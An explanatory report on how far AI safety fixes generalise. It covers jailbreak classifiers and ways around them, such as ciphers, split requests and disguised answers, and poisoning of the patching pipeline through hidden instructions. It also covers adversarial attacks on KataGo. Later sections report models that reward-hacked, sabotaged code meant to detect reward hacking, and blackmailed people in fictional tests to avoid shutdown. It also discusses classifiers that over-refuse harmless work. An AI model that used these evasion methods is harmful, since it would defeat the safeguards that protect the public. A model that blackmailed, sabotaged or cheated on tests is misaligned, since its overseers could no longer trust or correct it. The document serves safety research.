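Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government responded to their report with an export-control order, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Access returned on 1 July. The 99% figure shows that the patch handles the reported technique, but it is weak evidence that the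 patch would block others.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

A language model learns from text in many languages, codes and file formats, and can often understand requests in any of them. Its developers then teach it to refuse harmful requests using a much smaller set of examples, which cannot cover all those forms equally well. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in a rare language without having learned to refuse it in that language. Peng and colleagues cite several studies in which harmful requests written in little-used languages or simple ciphers sometimes got past a model's refusals.

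Training can also give a model conflicting goals. Developers reward it for following instructions and for refusing to cause harm, and some jailbreaks exploit the first goal to weaken the second. Blocking one wording of such a jailbreak leaves the conflict in place. Even a classifier may learn the wrong patterns if it is trained on only a few attacks. *DoubtProbe* (2026) warns that defences that do well on attacks like those in their training data may fail to keep up with new ones or rely too heavily on superficial features.

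One experiment suggests that safety training may add little protection against determined attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to get past a protected model. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and a safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding a classifier on the prompts cut the share to 2%, and adding another on the answers cut it to 0.5%. The sample understates the value of safety training against plain requests, because the attackers had often disguised their questions so heavily that even the model without safety training gave little harmful detail.

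### Learning from one example

Peng and colleagues proposed that developers stop aiming for a defence that resists every attack and instead learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. To test this, they used six attack strategies:

- rewording a request repeatedly with another model's help
- placing it inside an unrelated task
- persuading the model to change its rules
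- filling the prompt with examples of bad behaviour
- escalating gradually over a conversation
- writing the request in code

For each strategy, one test measured how often new attempts of the same kind succeeded. Another used an altered version of the strategy that the defence had not seen, such as one with a different code or an added trick. The training examples and the two tests each used a separate set of 100 harmful requests.

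The researchers protected three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an input filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the model. They had another language model write 1,000 variants of the observed examples for each jailbreak strategy. Five defences used these variants in different ways.

| Defence | How it uses the examples and variants | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Trains the input filter on them, together with harmless prompts | Best on both tests |
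| Text patterns | Writes rules that match suspicious strings | Strong on the same strategy, much weaker on altered versions |
| Similarity classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Also much weaker on altered versions |
| Examples for the filter | Shows the filter the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt | Lost less on altered versions than the two methods above |
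| Added reminder | Appends text to the user's prompt that reminds the model of its principles | Sometimes did better on altered versions, but gained little from extra variants |

After seeing one example of each jailbreak strategy, the retrained filter cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks using the same strategies and more than 15-fold for altered versions. Much of this reduction came from training on model-written variants of each example. Across both tests, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the filter trained without variants, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on 1,000 variants per strategy. Replacing the weakest variant-writing model with the strongest reduced successful attacks by about 40%, although results didn't improve steadily with the strength of the models in between.

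Some variants were faulty. One was supposed to be a request for a bomb but was a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency. Training a filter on that variant would teach it to block a harmless request.

All five defences refused more harmless requests than before, by a margin that Peng and colleagues considered acceptable. The retrained filter had the smallest increase, but they had adjusted it to keep its old refusal rate on the training data. The harmless prompts for training and testing also came from the same collection of real conversations, which they acknowledge probably helped. The increase might therefore be larger for users whose requests look different.

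Even a large reduction in a strategy's success rate may not stop an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a strategy originally worked half the time and each attempt is independent. An attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of success after a 240-fold reduction, and about 20 after a 15-fold reduction. A developer that suspends accounts after a few blocked attempts could make either number hard to reach, as long as attackers can't easily open new accounts.

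The retrained filter generalized well beyond the reported prompts, so it was much broader than a special-case patch. But the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so the tests did not include an adaptive attacker. Peng and colleagues warn that knowing how the response system works might help such an attacker.

### When the patching process becomes a target

Anthropic adopted the method for its own safeguards and tested it on about 16,000 prompts from an earlier exercise in which people tried to break its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

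That test was more realistic than Peng and colleagues' because people, rather than a fixed set of programs, produced the later attacks. But those people were attacking the old classifier, so the test shows whether a patch can cover later attacks that weren't designed to get around it. It doesn't show how attackers would respond to the patch.

The update also raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had begun to block more general biology. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could reverse much of the increase.

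Developers feed reported jailbreaks to a language model to get variants, which they use to train a classifier. In 2026, *Rapid Poison* showed that an attacker could corrupt this process by hiding instructions in a reported jailbreak. The language model can follow those instructions and add bad examples to the classifier's training data. When 1% of the training data was bad, nearly all the classifier's decisions on the targeted prompts changed.

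One version of the attack makes the classifier block harmless requests that share some feature, such as a subject or a keyword. Another creates a hidden exception that lets through jailbreaks containing a feature the attacker has chosen. This works even for strategies the developer has specifically trained the classifier to block. If a feature never appears in the dangerous examples, the classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of safety.

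Developers would probably notice a filter that failed everywhere, as the poisoned SpamBayes did, but a hidden exception is harder to detect because ordinary tests don't contain the feature that triggers it. Checking every variant before training would help but would take time, which the method is meant to save.

### Classifiers trained from a written policy

Developers can also create training data before any attack occurs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, start from a constitution, which is a written list of forbidden and allowed content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include high-school chemistry and common medicines.

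A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category. Other steps translate and paraphrase them or combine them with known jailbreak techniques. The classifier is therefore trained on forbidden subjects in many forms before an attacker tries them, which addresses one of the gaps in safety training. Developers can cover a new danger by adding it to the constitution and generating more data.

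One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway. Checking the answer can catch dangerous content whatever trick produced it, unless the content is also disguised.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it, offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak and estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which the researchers define as a method that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

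A later version, trained on a chemical-weapons constitution, was practical. In automated tests with unfamiliar attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. It increased refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The long human test and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems, though readers of the paper's abstract could easily think they come from the same one.

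Participants in a public challenge on chemical weapons eventually beat a related version of the classifiers. According to Anthropic, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Those four needed an average of about 50 hours.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in this generation of classifiers. Attackers could split a request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The researchers replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt, instead of training on examples of each disguise. This change targets a shared cause of many disguises, but it doesn't make the main model any less likely to answer.

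The new classifier cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper one in front of it. The cheap classifier doesn't refuse anything itself but sends suspicious conversations to the stronger one, so it can flag many harmless conversations without annoying users. In the final system, the cheap check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. This costs almost nothing because the model has already computed that activity. If the probe finds a conversation suspicious, the system combines its score with that of the stronger classifier:

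final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone, partly because they tend to make different mistakes. A disguise that fools the classifier reading the text may still leave traces in the model's internal activity. The probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second check.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Per million attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
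|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A high-risk weakness here is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

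Cost clearly fell, but the evidence that robustness improved is weaker. If the final system were no better than the old one, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 high-risk weaknesses in it, but they would still have roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together give firmer evidence, with eight weaknesses found in about 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. But the tests also used different main models and, in some cases, different questions and rewards.

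Participants in the paid tests may not represent the best attackers either. Cunningham and colleagues report that no participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but that experts outside the paid programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Even successful disguises can make a model less useful. In one test, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two kinds of disguise. An attacker who lacks the knowledge to spot the extra errors may gain little from the answers. But since one disguise reduced accuracy much less than the other, attackers may be able to find others that reduce it even less.

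The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that attacks were becoming harder. It reports that experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. AISI has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates them against the best-defended systems. Automation could undo some of the gain, since a program could do work that would take experts many hours.

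Developers can use the same automation to find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a system that government testers built to refine attacks automatically. The system turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic then used to improve its safeguards.

Published defences have done badly against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences and got past all of them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a related kind of attack and found that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an output check in ordinary program code held.

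### When is speed enough?

Anthropic doesn't expect any classifier to stop every attack, so it tries to make jailbreaks rare and to patch them quickly. In 2025 it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

Suppose that d days pass, on average, between the closing of one public jailbreak and the appearance of the next, and that closing each one takes c days. The share of time with an open jailbreak is

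c/(d + c).

If d is 45 and c is 5, a jailbreak is open 10% of the time. Doubling d with better classifiers would reduce this to about 5%, and so would halving c by patching twice as fast. The two improvements are equally effective against an attacker who needs help throughout a long project.

Doubling the time between jailbreaks works better than patching twice as fast against someone who needs only one answer, because the number of openings matters more to that person than how long each lasts. In this example, there are about seven openings a year. Doubling the time between jailbreaks reduces that to about four, while patching twice as fast leaves nearly eight. Attackers also keep any answers they saved before the patch.

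Anthropic's case for its safeguards therefore depends on how attackers would use a model. Anthropic assumes that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make and use a biological weapon. But it acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan in a short session and then carry it out without the model, and it is less confident that its safeguards would protect against that.

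Sharma and colleagues illustrate why long projects are harder with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If every step requires such an answer and the steps are independent, the chance of completing a project is 60% for one step but only 0.6% for ten. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because a method that works for one question is likely to work for the next. Anthropic therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and can tolerate some narrow ones.

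Peng and colleagues add that patching quickly works best when the developer learns about a jailbreak before anyone does serious harm with it. This is more likely if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning, or if attackers try them on minor requests first. Some people publish what they find instead of reporting it privately. SecurityWeek reported that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have got around Fable 5's restrictions shortly after its release. At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model.

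Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale for deciding which jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks need the fastest response. It rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic would also allow a higher rating for a jailbreak that has no near-term fix.

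The Amazon report would probably score very low on this scale. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic helped write the scale and had an interest in a low score, but government testers also judged its safeguards to be extremely strong. Even so, the government had considered the report serious enough to issue an order that took the model offline. Without an agreed standard, the same jailbreak could be treated as a routine bug or as a reason to withdraw a product.

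Patching a jailbreak after it succeeds is too late when a single answer could enable grave, irreversible harm that the attacker could not achieve with other tools. Developers have to block such requests in advance and accept more false alarms. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only tasks that Anthropic considers low-risk. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users lose some quality but can still get an answer.

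Even with that arrangement, broad blocking proved hard to sustain. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both research and weapons. An average refusal rate hides this problem. Even if the model refuses only one conversation in 2,000, the refusals fall mostly on the small group of people who work near the forbidden subjects. Sharma and colleagues had already found that their classifiers increased false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

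Developers can block less legitimate work by making exceptions for users they have vetted. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain blocks after checking who they are, how they protect their accounts and whether they have followed its rules. A vaccine laboratory can then continue its work while the classifiers stay strict for everyone else. But an attacker who stole an exempt organisation's password could get the same access without a jailbreak, and updating the classifiers would not stop them.

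## How far does training on known failures spread?

Peng and colleagues did not test their retrained jailbreak filter against an adaptive attacker. Researchers have run that harder test on programs that play the board game Go. Go should favour the defender, because an attacker has few legal moves at each turn and the best programs play far better than any person.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

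Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with only about 64 visits.

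Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network for a move in any position, but could not read the network's weights. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early when playing without search. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of these games, and its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

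Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could not change the result. This special-case patch worked and weakened the program only slightly. But when they trained an attacker against the patched program, the attacker found a much more serious weakness unrelated to passing. The attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. Against the version without the patch, it won 72% of games even at ten million visits.

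In this cyclic attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group while the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until the attacker can capture all of it with one move. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned the attack and used it to beat several leading programs. They can easily explain to a novice how to defend against it.

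### Three repairs and the attackers that beat them

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a superhuman program could learn the same defence. The simplest method was to practise on examples. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions containing rings. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker, but when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against it, the attacker's win rate rose to 92%. The extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and the attacker's new strategy differed only slightly from the old one.

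They also trained another attacker, starting from an early version of the original one. It found a way to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing. A rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented KataGo from recapturing. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids, so it had the information it needed. In February 2024 the developer added positions from these newer attacks to KataGo's training. Another attacker then beat the updated program with a larger, oblong ring.

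Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks that have beaten it. In each round they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were against itself. By the end, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, which had not trained against the intermediate versions, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program.

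The remaining defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one through self-play. It won two of three games against professionals but was still vulnerable to a retrained cyclic attacker. It also lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

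| Defence | How the new attacker won | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions, May 2024 version | Large, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Long ring, with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
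| Nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker had won 97% of games against the unrepaired program, while the new low-compute attacker won only 4% against the repaired one and had stopped improving. The last attacker from the nine rounds, which won 42% at 65,536 visits, used 26% as much computing power as the defended program. The original attack had used less than 14%, so a strong attack now required more computing power. The repair helped much less when KataGo searched little. At 256 visits, the low-compute attacker learned to win most games sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unrepaired program.

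All the attackers from the nine rounds used rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person defends against all of them in much the same way. Training the network against one kind of ring did not carry over smoothly to the next, so what people would call a single failure class behaved like many separate failures.

Finding attacks on KataGo took 18 times as much computing power as training it to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but they don't know how large the collection would have to be.

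They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays an equal opponent with the same habits of judgement may never face the positions it misjudges, but they have not tested this. The transformer result makes convolution an unlikely cause, although a much deeper transformer or another design might still solve the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests ResTNet, a network that combines the two designs, against the original cyclic attacker. Tseng and colleagues report that concurrent work found such a hybrid more robust than a similar convolutional network, but still vulnerable. KataGo achieved a perfect score against the original attacker after its first repair, so a hybrid with a perfect score would only match that result.

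### Shortcuts that replace each other

Training can move an image recognition model from one weakness to another even though, unlike a Go program, it has no opponent looking for the next one. Image models often learn shortcuts, which are cues that usually accompany the right answer without being part of it. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of pictures called UrbanCars to study what happens when a model has two shortcuts available.

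The task is to tell city cars from country cars by their bodies. In the training pictures, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does a second object near the car, such as a fire hydrant for city cars or a cow for country cars. Several existing methods can reduce a model's reliance on a labelled shortcut. When the researchers labelled only the background, these methods made models rely less on the background but more on the second object.

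This happens because a model that ignores the background and looks only for hydrants and cows is still right 95% of the time. If the two cues are independent for each type of car, both are misleading in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of pictures. In a training set of 10,000 pictures, only the car itself would indicate the right answer in about 25. Removing one shortcut therefore does little to reward a model for learning the shape of the car.

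The researchers found a similar problem in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many of its pictures of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters, and nearly every modern model they tested associated the watermark with cartons. Some methods for reducing reliance on other shortcuts increased reliance on this one. Their own method trains a separate final layer for each known shortcut, using pictures altered to make that shortcut useless, and then combines the layers. It reduced reliance on several shortcuts at once, but it can only target shortcuts that somebody has already identified, and the watermark had been in a heavily studied dataset for years before the researchers found it.

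### Changing one fact

Editing a single fact in a language model is about as narrow as a correction can be. The edit's spread is also easy to check, because one fact implies others. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, for example, visitors would have to go to Italy to see it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat one layer of a model as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads "the Eiffel Tower", the layer receives a list of numbers k\*, called a key, and multiplies it by a matrix W. The result, Wk\*, carries information about the tower. To move the tower to Rome, the editor finds an output v\* that leads the model to answer "Rome", then changes W so that k\* produces v\*. Many changes to W would do this, and the method picks the one that disturbs the layer's other outputs least. For any other key k, the output changes by

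(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*),

where C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives. The fraction on the right measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 1 for the edited key and close to 0 for an unrelated one.

The formula explains why the edit carries over to rewordings of a question but not always to related questions. "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "Which city has the Eiffel Tower?" produce similar keys, so the edit affects both answers. It also leaves unrelated facts unchanged. But a question about Rome's famous landmarks starts from a different key, so the edit may barely affect the answer.

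Two 2023 papers found that editing a fact in a language model often failed to correct the model's answers about things that follow from that fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, by Cohen, Biran and colleagues, tested existing editing methods on 5,000 edits, with questions about the consequences of each. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights, so the models could work out many of the consequences when given the fact, but editing the weights did not lead them to do so. *MQuAKE*, by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, tested questions that depend on a chain of facts. For example, after an edit that replaced Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, a model should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse. Edited models could usually recall the new fact but did very badly on these questions. Newer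 models and editing methods may do better.

The same kind of edit can spread much further when the failures share a key. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) edited an image model that misidentified vehicles on snow. They made the network respond to snow under a vehicle as it normally responded to a road. Using an example from one class of vehicle reduced errors on other classes too. The network represented snow similarly in all these failures, so one change affected them all.

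Similarly, in Tanno and colleagues' repair method, erasing one bad training example can correct many outputs only if that example influenced all of them.

### Safety training that covered only conversations

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, have recently studied how far a correction to behaviour spreads. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025), which describes an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the intended task.

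The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat made a program exit with a success code before any test could fail. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

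They then gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers in conversations. The model began to behave well on tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes several steps on its own. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

More varied safety training reduced the problem on agentic tasks as well. The researchers also tried telling the model during its coding training that cheating was acceptable there. The model still learned to cheat, which would need a separate fix, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

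Anthropic had found a similar gap in its own Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of the models' training had encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In situations that this training didn't cover, the models fell back on what they had learned from general text.

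The researchers tested the effect of variety by changing the setting of their safety exercises but not the users' requests. They added descriptions of tools that the model never needed and made the standing instructions longer and more varied. None of these exercises put the model in a position to blackmail anyone, yet its behaviour on the blackmail tests and similar ones improved faster than before. The effect was small, but the experiment isolates variety better than most because the requests stayed the same.

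### Examples, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues also compared several kinds of corrective training on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional situations that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, the average rate was 22%.

The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of similar situations and kept about 10,000 responses in which it did not take the unethical option. Training on these responses reduced the rate at which Claude took the unethical option only to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test.

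The researchers then generated responses using an extra prompt instruction to be honest, work openly within the rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss why an action would be wrong, while the earlier ones might simply do the assigned work. Training on the new responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
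|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Situations like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Situations like the test, with good behaviour and ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data was the least like the test. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude gave careful advice. Claude faced no dilemma of its own and had no tools. This data worked as well as the largest set of test-like situations, though it contained about 1/28 as much text.

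The content of the answers mattered far more than the advice format. Claude wrote a first response to each user, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less often than with no extra training.

These results support teaching reasons, but the extra instruction and the rewriting could also have made the responses clearer, more cautious or more consistent, which may explain part of the effect. A stricter test would keep the decisions and the quality of writing the same and replace the good reasons with irrelevant ones.

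On a broader automated assessment that went beyond the three situations, the model trained on advice misbehaved least overall, while training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had trained on situations like the test and almost never committed blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

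Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the problem makes sense when the problem is narrow, such as one particular jailbreak. They object to it for blackmail because they see blackmail as one symptom of a wider fault. Training on the symptom can also make the test that revealed it less useful, because a low score is no longer good evidence about the wider fault.

### Do stories about well-behaved AIs help?

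When safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model may rely on what it learned from general text. If so, changing that text might correct its behaviour in many situations at once. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models learned from science fiction what an AI does when someone threatens to switch it off. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, since safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves but perhaps less about how AIs behave in general.

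Researchers wrote new stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution and trained a model on 14 million tokens of them before the usual chat training. The model then misbehaved significantly less, even though the stories did not target blackmail or the other test situations. A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted after further training on harmlessness.

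OpenAI had a much less encouraging result two months earlier, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* The researchers used a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the right action, another on documents in which AIs chose the wrong one, and gave a third no such documents. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

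On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on good examples first. On more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples scored about the same, and both did as well as or better than the copy with no documents. On one chat test, which measured concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. On agentic tests, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

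OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent, which could have helped the models learn good behaviour later. For blackmail, however, good examples did help more than bad ones, so the two companies' results conflict less on blackmail than on whether the benefit spreads.

OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, so adding reasons to training text does not guarantee a broad correction. But Anthropic's experiments differed in other ways, using a written constitution, stories that described a character's thinking in detail, and some safety training afterwards. Nobody has varied these features one at a time across both companies' models, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

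### What decides the reach of a correction?

The evidence is strongest for variety, because researchers have deliberately changed it and measured the result. More varied safety training helped in both of Anthropic's studies, and Peng and colleagues' filter improved when trained on many variants of each jailbreak. But the variety has to cover the differences that affect the model's behavior, and people may not know what those are. KataGo trained against nine generations of ring attacks and still lost to another kind. Waymo's extra data on school buses did not end the violations either, though a remote assistant's mistake caused at least one of them.

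Whether a correction fixes the underlying cause also seems to depend on how the model represents that cause. The snow edit tested this directly. Researchers changed the network's response to one feature, and errors fell across several classes. KataGo may have no single representation of "a ring in danger", which would fit its repeated failures, but this is still a conjecture. There is better evidence that science fiction contributed to blackmail, because adding different stories changed the behaviour. That does not prove the link, however, since a remedy can work without acting on the original cause.

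One company got strong results from teaching models reasons, and another found a partial counterexample. Kutasov and colleagues believe a model that has learned the principles can apply them in situations nobody listed. They say they do not fully understand why their methods work, and they tested mainly small and medium-sized models.

Developers can also train a model on character traits, which are broader than a list of cases. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The model's behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the subjects used in training, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undo them.

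Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with public models and their own training data. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed the same broad improvement after only 100 training steps (about 51,000 sampled answers). The effect was much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. If so, a correction that spreads widely in one model could hardly spread at all in its successor.

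The kind of success that Kutasov and colleagues describe may not be typical, even at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which highlights the methods that generalised surprisingly well. Lindsey's team studies models' internal activity and now puts more of its effort into finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. If that work succeeds, developers could check whether two failures share a cause before they choose training examples to correct them.

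## Do patches pile up as technical debt?

Developers who cannot find the root cause of a failure can still patch it, and a large AI system may accumulate many such patches over the years. One patch usually adds little work, but the hundredth may add more because it has to work alongside the other 99. Software engineers call the future work created by quick changes that make a system harder to understand and alter "technical debt". The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. As with a loan, there are often good reasons to take on the debt.

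In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied the idea of technical debt to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They were engineers who had maintained large prediction systems, and they argued that these systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software plus others of their own, because their behaviour depends on data as well as code.

### How a correction can harm a better model

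One of those problems is entanglement. Training sets a model's weights together, so a change to one input can alter how the model uses all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and apply it to training settings and the choice of data as well. For example, the image models that stopped relying on the background began to rely more on a nearby hydrant or cow.

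Entanglement also arises between models. Suppose a system averages two models' estimates, one always 4 too high and the other always 4 too low, so the average is exactly right. If engineers improve the second model until its estimate is only 1 too high, the average becomes 2.5 too high, and the system as a whole is less accurate than before.

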